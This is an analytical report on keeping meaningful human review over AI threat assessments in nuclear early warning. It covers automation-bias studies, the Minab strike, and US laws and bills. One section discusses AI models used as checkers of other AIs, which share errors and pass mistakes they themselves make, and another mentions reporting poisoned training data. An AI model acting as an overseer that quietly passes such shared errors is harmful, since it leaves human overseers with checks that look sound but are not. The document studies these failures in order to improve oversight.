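*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This shortfall was slightly larger for tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a warning.

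Whether people or the AI did better alone made a large difference to how well they did together. In one set of experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so people changed some of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it.

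If that holds for missile warning, a human check should help most on questions that people can answer better than the software. For example, an officer may know that Norway has announced a rocket launch, or that an adversary is holding a military exercise. But the officer may add nothing, or do harm, by second-guessing a classifier on whether a patch of heat comes from a rocket engine.

However, average accuracy is the wrong measure for a nuclear safeguard. A reviewer who wrongly queried several reports of real missile tests but stopped one false report of an attack would lower the average and still be well worth having. The meta-analysis does not separate querying a correct report from accepting a false one. Its results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

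### Explanations, confidence scores and fluent text

Vaccaro and colleagues found that having an AI explain its answer or show how confident it is had no significant effect on average. Designers often hope these features will help people catch more errors. Some kinds of explanation may still help, while others may do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which reports that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to question the output and verify it independently.

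These findings weaken the case for relying on the confidence scores and visible reasoning that the Defense Innovation Unit wants in its threat-intelligence software. These features could still help a reviewer who has time to check the reasoning against the original data. A reviewer with five minutes may be able to read the explanation but not check it, and a plausible explanation could then make a false warning more convincing.

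Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the widespread use of language models at work. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that language models will make deference worse because people mistake fluent text for the product of reasoning and judgement. Leaders may then be more willing to follow a model's recommendation on whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller do not test this by experiment, but they identify a real difference from earlier research. Skitka's students could compare a short instruction with a gauge on the same screen, while an officer reading a model's summary of hundreds of reports has no such gauge.

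### The school in Minab

The American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may be a real-world example of an error of omission. Much of what is publicly known about AI's part in the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials, some of whom described an internal Pentagon inquiry. Several news organisations have repeated Bloomberg's findings, but this does not independently confirm them.

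The basic error was relying on outdated information. According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, US military databases had listed the school site for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the military compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that officials reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

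The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images already showed the school's football field by then. The official images may have been older than reported, or people may have failed to recognise what was in them.

The role of the Maven Smart System is disputed. This Palantir software combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff select targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some staff at US Central Command relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the problems in this case. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for data quality or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Zee News also reports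 no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself.

Both accounts could be true. If Central Command staff believed that Maven would flag outdated records, which it may not have been designed to do, they could have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the records were current, even if the software produced no false statements. Skitka's students missed gauges in the red zone in the same way, although they knew that their aid sometimes failed to report events.

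Haste and staff cuts also contributed to the Minab school strike. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that work on target lists took minutes with Maven's help, when it could once take hours. The government had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and nobody from them reviewed the site. The officials described a series of preventable lapses with no single decisive error. The same outdated entry could have led to the same strike without AI, so the public evidence does not establish that AI caused it.

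Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. The tools might have caught the Minab error with access to the analyst's 2019 note. They might also give staff a new reason to assume the software has done the checking.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed its report. The dispute is about the attack's legality, and the published accounts include no conclusion from the mission about Maven.

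Minab involved conventional targeting, but a nuclear reviewer could face the same problem. Anyone who checked the target against the main database would have found it listed as a military facility, because the error was in the database itself. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check other sources.

### From students to warning crews

None of these experiments tested the crews who judge missile warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students who had not yet become officers. They recommend testing sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, and mid- or late-career officers.

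The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure itself. People changed their answers slightly more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but those rounds could combine a shorter time limit with a more heavily obscured aircraft, and the analysis does not separate the two. All the rounds lasted seconds, while a nuclear reviewer might have five minutes. A few minutes could be enough to telephone another command post, which the students could not do. Nobody can calculate from these results how many more false warnings a reviewer would approve with two minutes instead of five.

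Warning crews might do better than Skitka's students because they train for the task, practise it constantly and have dismissed many false warnings, as in 1979 and 1980. But they might also do worse, because the students had gauges they knew were always right and could see the correct answer on the screen. A warning officer has no such instrument, and evidence from a second sensor may not have arrived.

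Fear could make an officer better or worse at catching a machine's mistakes. A student in a laboratory loses nothing by making a mistake, so an officer who might be helping to start a nuclear war could check far more carefully. But the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries knew that lives depended on their decisions, and they still fired at the wrong aircraft.

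## What would a meaningful human review require?

A crew that catches almost no false alarms could still satisfy a rule that asks only for "meaningful human review". To prevent this, the rule would have to list conditions that an inspector could check. Attendees at the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no official process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. It warns about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to give a person influence but make no real difference. A reject button would be a pseudo-option if a rejected warning still went to the president marked "reviewed".

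Applied to a warning of nuclear attack, these general requirements suggest eight conditions that someone could test.

### Eight conditions

The reviewer needs independent evidence, because otherwise whatever misled the AI will mislead the reviewer too. An exercise team could test for independence by corrupting the AI's input and checking whether the reviewer's other source also changes. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, and that catching the error required someone who could look outside those data. Officers actually caught it using direct sensor data, but Lin's argument would hold if a simulation or cyberattack entered at the sensors. The reviewer would then need another kind of evidence, such as intelligence on what the adversary's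 other forces were doing.

Reviewers also need the data behind the assessment. Lin imagines a chain that is automated all the way from the satellites to a high-confidence recommendation. The leader who receives it is a human in the loop but knows only what the AI has reported. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) tests a similar problem with language models. Each invented record had a randomly chosen true value, which a model had to work out from three earlier reports that might be wrong. Reasoning about the reports could not supply the missing facts, so the reliable remedy was to read the record. A reviewer with three reports that all repeat one AI summary is in the same position. Inspectors could plant a summary that contradicts its sources and see whether reviewers can open the sources in time to notice.

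A label should show which parts of an assessment AI produced. Shanahan wants US national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask. One expert interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) feared that a polished AI briefing could lead a president to believe that subordinates had already weighed the information. A label on the whole document would mean little if nearly every document carried one. A better test is to pick sentences from a finished briefing and ask staff to trace each to a person, a sensor or a model.

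The assessment should also state what is uncertain and by how much. A background paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop contrasts a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". The red box adds urgency and an inference about intent. If reviewers approve more warnings when they see the red version of the same evidence, the display is influencing them. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, and a person chooses if there is more than one. For a patch of heat, the set might be "missile" and "sunlight on cloud". The guarantee holds only if new events resemble those used to calibrate the system, which nobody could promise for a nuclear attack.

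Reviewers need enough time to use the evidence. Otherwise they may rely more on the AI, as pathology experts appeared to do under time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Planners could time reviewers on realistic cases, starting when they receive the evidence. If most reviewers cannot finish in the time available before the briefing, their approval means little.

A competent reviewer knows how this particular AI tends to fail and can judge a warning without it. Shaw and colleagues warn that people who delegate a task to AI may lose the skill of doing it themselves. Switching the AI off during some exercises would test whether reviewers have kept that skill, but this is possible only if the rest of the system works without the AI. Lin lists this separability among the features that make AI less risky in nuclear settings.

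A reviewer may formally have the authority to reject a warning but fear the consequences of using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists damage to reputation and the harm from delay among the factors that affect whether a person can realistically intervene. Inspectors should therefore read the rules and also examine what happened to people who rejected or delayed a warning, such as the two crews relieved of duty for taking eight minutes.

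The last condition is a rule, agreed in advance, for what happens when the reviewer and the machine disagree or the time runs out.

### Disagreement and expiry

In October 1979, one radar reported a missile and no other radar confirmed it. The Pentagon's duty officer rightly held off calling senior officials, but had to improvise that decision.

Suppose an AI system reports an attack and the reviewer rejects the report. If the rejection stops the warning, one mistaken officer could keep the president from learning of a real attack. If the warning goes to the president with the rejection attached, the president has to settle a technical dispute in minutes. One compromise is for staff to tell the president about the disputed warning and the reviewer's reasons, but not present nuclear options until new evidence has settled the dispute. In the meantime, they could move the president to safety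 or get bombers off the ground. This rule would bind the staff, but a president could still ask for the options.

The reviewer may also see signs of an attack that the AI has dismissed. Unless the reviewer can then raise a warning without the AI's agreement, the AI can block warnings of attack.

It is harder to decide what should happen if time runs out before the reviewer responds. If silence counts as approval, warnings will pass unchecked whenever the reviewer is too slow or overloaded. If silence counts as rejection, an adversary could suppress a true warning by cutting the reviewer's communications or flooding the centre with false tracks. Staff could instead tell the president that the warning is unverified, what evidence is missing and when it should arrive, without presenting nuclear options.

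Under this rule, evidence of a real massive attack might arrive too late to launch the ICBMs, leaving the president to rely on submarines and any surviving bombers. Anyone who considers launch on warning essential will reject the rule for that reason. But a rule that made the nuclear options available when time ran out would not protect against a fast, convincing false alarm, which is when a check matters most.

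The rule should also specify who may relax it in a crisis, as site commanders in the regional missile-warning network can relax theirs.

### Who checks, and in what order

In one design, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, while others saw them only after giving a provisional diagnosis.

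Radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. But they rarely changed their minds after seeing its answers, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it sometimes led them to a wrong diagnosis. For a nuclear check, that loss of accuracy may be worth accepting, because the reviewer's role is to judge independently of the machine.

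Asking reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's works only if they can see information the AI has not already selected. A crew could look at the raw satellite data before the classifier's verdict appears, but an analyst could not read hundreds of intelligence reports before every summary. The AI could instead give the analyst the evidence for and against several explanations without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that with this kind of aid, people demand about as much evidence before deciding as they do with no AI.

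Another design has two people judge separately. For the second judgment to add much, they should sit at different command posts and use different data, unlike Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen. People working apart can still make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software testing, acknowledges this but argues that a person's errors should overlap with a machine's less than a second machine's would. That is reasonable, but less so for a person who has spent years learning from the machine's displays.

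A standing team could also argue that each alarm is false. Shanahan calls for rigorous red teaming, in which specialists look for weaknesses, during advance studies of AI in and around the nuclear system. The standing team would do similar work on live warnings. Its members would have to propose a specific innocent explanation and say what evidence would disprove it. Otherwise, officials would soon learn to ignore a team that always objects.

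The team would not have time to assemble such an argument during a missile alarm. It could instead prepare a daily list of likely causes of error, such as announced rocket launches, objects about to fall from orbit and times when sunlight could strike a satellite's detectors. This list would have covered the Norwegian rocket, the falling rocket bodies of 1979 and perhaps Petrov's alarm. With strategic warning, the team would have time to challenge the assessment itself.

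### Why a second AI may share the first one's errors

A second AI is the cheapest and fastest checker. Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule" for early warning, in which several distinct models vote so that one model's fabrication or bias does not cause a false alarm. Voting helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake.

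Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found strong overlap among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The models judged which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where zero would mean no relationship and one would mean that they always erred together. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

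effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three models and a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.4.

In a hypothetical warning system, the same correlation would remove much of the benefit of a second checker. If two AI checkers each missed 10% of false alarms and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would.

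Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer. Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones and got more independent information, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate on the 400 pairs than the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies.

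The causes probably include similar training data and methods, though Hossain and colleagues did not establish which mattered. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) also points out that an AI model reviewing another model's computer code has nothing to compare the code with if it is given only that code. A model that checks an intelligence summary without the original reports would have the same limitation.

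*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), however, reports that on a broad multiple-choice test, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. So a different model can catch some mistakes while repeating others. A sensible reviewer would treat a second AI's disagreement as a reason to look harder at the assessment, and its agreement as weak evidence that the assessment is correct.

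None of these studies tested missile-warning software. A classifier for infrared tracks differs from a language model, but two classifiers trained on the same archive and simulated attacks would share an obvious weakness.

### Measuring whether the review works

The most direct test of human review is to plant false alarms in exercises and count how many the reviewers confirm as real. The exercises must also simulate real attacks, since a reviewer who rejected every alarm would otherwise get a perfect score.

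*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, uses planted errors and a method called signal detection theory to separate two abilities that a simple score mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting something. Sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(share of false alarms rejected) − z(share of real attacks rejected)

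The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer who approved 99% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms would score about 3.6. The one who approved 90% of false alarms would score 1.0. The sceptical reviewer, who approved 70% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, would score about 2.9. The sceptical reviewer stops the most false alarms because they are readier to reject everything, but they are worse than the first reviewer at telling real attacks from false alarms.

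Reliably estimating how often a reviewer approves false alarms requires many tests. A reviewer would have to reject 29 planted false alarms in a row to show with 95% confidence that the approval rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 in a row, which is nearly six years of testing at one a week. Pooling results from several crews would be faster but could hide a weak crew's errors.

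The tests also have to be realistic, because reviewers who know they are in an exercise may try harder than usual. Airport X-ray machines test screeners by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then revealing the test once the screener has responded. A warning centre could similarly send a planted alarm to the reviewer's screen alone and intercept the answer before it went further. But a good reviewer might telephone another command post, so staff there would have to know about the test and respond as if the alarm were real. The exercise would also need separate computers, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979, and a way to stop immediately if a real warning arrived.

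Centres should also record how often reviewers reject the AI's everyday assessments, such as whether a track is a missile. The rate alone is ambiguous, because a crew that agrees with the AI 99% of the time may have an excellent AI or may have stopped checking. A later audit can establish what each event was and compare the crew's errors with the AI's. The audit should use computer logs of which data reviewers opened before approving, rather than reviewers' memories, since the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues remembered seeing cues that had not been there.

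Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week would require at least four full-time staff, not counting cover for leave, illness and training. Having two reviewers work separately would require more than eight. Most shifts would be uneventful, and Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight fails if the work is too dull for a normal person to stay focused. Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue but require more staff.

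Planted false alarms could keep reviewers alert and give them practice at rejecting the AI's assessments. If there are too many, reviewers may assume that the next alarm is another test and dismiss a real attack. Large exercises could also alarm an adversary. Nobody has published evidence on how many drills would be best for a nuclear warning crew, so a military would have to start with a few and watch whether reviewers became slower to accept alarms that simulate a real attack.

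### Two warnings

Suppose a machine-learning classifier reports that Russia has launched 40 ICBMs, and the reviewer has about five minutes before the president's briefing. Or suppose a language model reads 300 intercepted messages, satellite image reports and news articles, then concludes that an adversary is preparing to launch a nuclear strike within three days.

| Condition | Satellite alarm | Language-model report |
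|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Fails: ground radar would report after the briefing starts | Partly met: images may confirm movements but not intentions |
| Underlying data | Met if the command post keeps the direct satellite feed | Met only if the reviewer may open all 300 sources |
| Label | Met: the crew knows which software classified the tracks | Likely to fail once staff copy the text into other reports |
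| Stated uncertainty | Partly met: testable for "missile" but not for "attack" | Fails: no past nuclear attacks to calibrate against |
| Enough time | Fails for a full check | Met, unless officials treat the predicted date as a deadline |
| Competence | Partly met: crews know missiles but may never have seen this AI fail | Depends on analysts who know the adversary's normal behaviour |
| Authority without penalty | Doubtful, given what happened to the two slow crews | Unknown |
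| Rule for disagreement and expiry | None made public | None made public |

In the satellite case, the reviewer can compare the reported heat with the direct feed, look for a known source of error and call another command post. If the display is wrong and the satellites have detected nothing, these checks should be enough to reject the warning, as they were in 1979. If the heat is real but the classifier has misread it, the reviewer probably can't establish that in five minutes. An honest reviewer would then have to answer "unverified", and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the expiry rule.

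The language-model report looks safer at first because people have days to validate it. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about situations with that much time. If five analysts split the 300 sources and spent five minutes on each, they could read them all in five hours. They could find invented troop movements, missing caveats and cases where several reports came from one informant.

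But the workshop's reassurance depends on people having both the time and the ability to validate the output. Lin considers AI less risky where people can compare its output with a clear ground truth, and singles out judgements of intent as a poor fit. The analysts could establish that missile launchers had left their base, but they had no comparable way to establish that the adversary intended to fire them, so they might still disagree about intent after three more days.

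Reviewers should approve or reject each claim in the AI's report separately. For example, they could report the confirmed movement of launchers to their superiors, mark the prediction of an attack as unverified, and ask for new intelligence. The prediction should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a day, unless a named person renews it based on new evidence. Otherwise it could remain in the files and make the next satellite alarm seem more believable.

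## Do existing laws and pledges cover the assessment or only the launch?

Suppose a satellite classifier wrongly reports 40 Russian missiles, a human reviewer approves the report after a glance, and the president orders a launch. Governments have repeatedly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. This launch would break hardly any of those promises, because one person reviewed the warning and another gave the order.

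The pledges cover different steps. A launch rule governs who or what decides to use a nuclear weapon or carries out the order, a targeting rule governs who or what chooses the places to strike, and an assessment rule governs the threat assessment behind the decision. A single AI tool can fall under several of these rules. For example, software that tracks an adversary's mobile launchers could produce both a list of targets and a warning that the launchers are preparing to fire. A ban on AI targeting would forbid using the software to produce the list but would still allow the warning.

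The measures also differ in legal force. A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, while a president or defence secretary can replace a policy document. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law. Pledges between governments and UN General Assembly resolutions carry political weight, but no court can enforce them.

### "Informing and executing"

The broadest American wording is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. In it, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise extends to threat assessments as well as the launch, because "informing" covers what the president has been told.

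Britain, France and the United States jointly made almost the same promise in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 60 countries endorsed similar wording at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not. A separate American-led declaration on military AI included the nuclear promise in its first version, in February 2023. The State Department removed the promise before other governments began to endorse the declaration that November.

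In October 2024 the White House prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear how much force the rules still have. General Cotton repeated their wording to the Senate in March 2025, after the change of government.

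None of these documents explains which actions are "critical". The warning chain already contains automatic steps, such as the first alert from satellite data. Officials who think the present chain meets the pledge must believe either that these steps are not critical or that having a person later in the chain is enough. On either view, software that discards a track before any operator sees it might also be acceptable. A stricter reading would require a person to see at least some of the rejected tracks, because the president is badly informed if the software rejects a real missile and he never hears of it.

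The promise is also weak where it clearly applies. It requires a person to be present but does not specify what that person must do. It does not require independent evidence, enough time or the power to reject a warning. These pledges therefore cover the assessment without requiring anyone to check it properly.

### Enacted law and the Pentagon's directive

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists three things to protect: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

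That list includes "execution" but not "informing", and validating a communication confirms only that an order is genuine. Someone could argue that "nuclear safeguards" is broad enough to include dual phenomenology and the warning conferences, but this would be a stretch because the examples Congress chose all concern weapons and orders. The section also sets no penalty, test or reporting duty, so an official who ignored it would face consequences only if Congress chose to act.

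Pentagon Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive would cover a weapon like the Patriot but not an infrared satellite or the software that sorts its tracks, because it does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons.

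The Pentagon ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026. The new version could cover decision-support software or loosen the rules for weapons, and the defence secretary can make either change without a vote in Congress.

General AI laws do not cover the assessment either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even without that exclusion, the Act would have affected only the nuclear warning system of France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member.

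### Bills that ban AI launch and targeting

The best-known American proposal is the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced in 2023. It would have barred federal spending on autonomous weapons that launched nuclear weapons, or selected targets for them, without meaningful human control. Congress never enacted the bill, though some websites describe it as passed, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its definition of human control covered the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use, all of which a president acting on a false warning would still have controlled.

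Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", but it contains nothing about warning or assessment. The defence secretary could waive some of the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

Slotkin's wording is somewhat unclear even as a rule about launches. Read literally, it covers carrying out a launch, so it would not cover an AI system that recommended one to the president. It might also cover more than she intended, such as Major General Neuman's idea of using AI to find the safest route for a message to the forces. If the message were a launch order, finding that route could count as part of executing a launch.

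Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. It would ban AI from executing a nuclear launch and from "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". This would prevent a language model from choosing which bases to strike. But the bill does not define selection, so if a model ranked 500 sites and an officer accepted the top 50, a lawyer could argue either that the model had selected the targets or that the officer had.

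The most useful part of Gillibrand's bill for human verification is a separate process for what it calls high-consequence uses of AI. Before the Pentagon put such a system into operation, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. The official would have to ensure, as appropriate to the system, that the department had:

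- tested it under realistic conditions, with an adversary's interference where feasible
- documented its known limitations and the ways it fails
- prepared fallback procedures
- kept logs good enough for a later investigation

The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days before first using each category of system or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards.

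It is uncertain whether this process would apply to AI in nuclear warning. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application includes uses relating to nuclear command, control and communications, but only if the defence secretary designates them. The only nuclear uses the secretary must designate are those in which AI selects targets or launches or detonates a weapon. The bill also bans those uses outright, so it would require an approval process for uses that nobody could lawfully approve.

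A summary from Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), describes the approval requirement as covering nuclear command and control. She therefore probably wants it to apply to warning software, but the bill's text would let a secretary who disagrees leave that software out. The secretary could still designate it under a catch-all category for systems whose failure could cause "strategic surprise" or "major mission failure". Nuclear threat assessment could be added to the mandatory list with one line of text.

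If the process did apply, some of the conditions for a meaningful review would become law. The bill would give the people accountable for a system:

- training in how it fails
- access to the information needed to understand its important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible"
- the authority and practical ability to override it or switch it off
- a procedure for passing uncertain results to someone else

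The phrase about technical feasibility could become a loophole for a neural network whose reasoning nobody can explain. It should not excuse withholding the satellite data or intelligence reports the network used, because a command post can display those without explaining the network.

The bill does not require independent evidence, a minimum review time or labels on AI-written text, and it sets no rule for what happens when time runs out. Its approval process also covers the tool as a whole, whereas human verification would apply to each warning. An under secretary might approve a classifier in March after excellent tests, and in September a crew could still pass on its false alarm without looking at the satellite data.

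Another part of the bill would help with corrupted models. A contractor that supplies an advanced AI model would have to report stolen model weights or poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovering the problem, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. Such a report could lead analysts to re-examine a strategic warning filed a week earlier, but it would arrive long after a missile alarm was over.

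### Schiff's bill and its exceptions

Senator Adam Schiff's S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes closer to covering the assessment than the other two Senate bills. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI in a way that removes a human from the decision-making chain for "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The bill lists starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons as one such decision. Another clause applies the ban to all the Pentagon's activities, including intelligence analysis. If enacted, the bill would make the promise in the 2022 posture review a legal prohibition.

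The ban would apply if removing the human were the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of using AI. The word "outcome" could matter a great deal if analysts stopped opening the sources and signed whatever a language model wrote. Nobody would have intended to remove them, and their names would still be on the document, but a strict inspector might say that removal had been the outcome. The Pentagon could reply that a person who signs is still in the chain. The bill does not settle this because it does not specify what the human has to do.

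The exceptions in Schiff's bill create a larger problem because they also limit its ban on removing humans, which is meant to apply well beyond weapons. They closely follow the exclusions in Directive 3000.09, which make sense in a document about weapons. The bill exempts unarmed platforms, which could include warning satellites, and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which could include the software that sorts and merges the satellites' data. It also exempts systems whose only purpose and effect is to identify potential targets without human intervention.

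Courts generally try not to read one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless. The ban explicitly covers intelligence analysis, and the same section restricts AI surveillance of people in the United States. Neither provision would make much sense if all non-weapon systems were exempt. A judge could also decide that a language model that writes summaries is not "autonomous or semi-autonomous" in the relevant sense, since the bill defines those words only for weapons. The narrower reading of the exceptions seems better, but a classified dispute about nuclear warning might never reach a judge. The Pentagon's lawyers would probably decide, and they could choose the reading that gives the department more freedom. Limiting the exceptions to the bill's weapons provisions would remove the doubt.

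Several of the more practical safeguards in Schiff's bill apply only to weapon systems. Operators would receive timely information about the quality and sufficiency of the data a weapon system relied on. Testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, so this test would be optional even for weapons.

Other provisions have no such limit. Twice a year, the Pentagon would have to send Congress an assessment of how well human oversight worked in significant operational uses of AI. People who use AI in national security systems would also have a protected way to report safety concerns. An officer who thought colleagues were approving AI-generated warnings without reading them could report it this way, but only after it had happened.

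### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

All three Senate bills went to the Armed Services Committee, which wrote AI rules into S. 4784, its version of the annual defence authorisation bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the language mostly follows a proposal by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

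The more natural reading of the clause is that a machine may not make the decision, which makes it a launch rule. Using AI "for" a decision could also include using it to inform the person who decides, but that reading would ban AI-generated threat assessments altogether, along with the decision-support tools that Cotton said STRATCOM was developing. The committee is unlikely to have meant this, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

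The committee's draft also provides for a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be valuable for nuclear warning, where much of the public evidence comes from two years of American false alarms. But the surrounding rules concern autonomous weapons and the use of force, so a false missile track might not count. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

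Published accounts of the bill mention no rule about checking warnings. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) lists the bill's main nuclear provisions, which cover missiles, bombers, warheads and reports on the size of the force, and does not mention AI. The closest item it lists is a briefing on the Pentagon's efforts to reduce nuclear and space risks with Russia and China. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the bill's table of contents, where the heading of section 1506 refers to the delivery of a missile-warning radar system but does not suggest any rule about how people should use it.

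The committee approved the bill on 10 June by 18 votes to 9. Gillibrand, Slotkin and Mark Kelly voted against it, although the committee had used substantial parts of Kelly's AI proposal. They were voting on a $1.15 trillion package, so their votes do not show that they opposed the nuclear clause.

The bill stalled on the Senate floor. A vote to move towards debating it failed on 14 July, with 46 against and only 50 of the 60 votes needed in favour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a senator made another motion to take it up on 27 July.

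The House passed a different defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It is unclear whether that bill has an equivalent of the Senate committee's nuclear clause.

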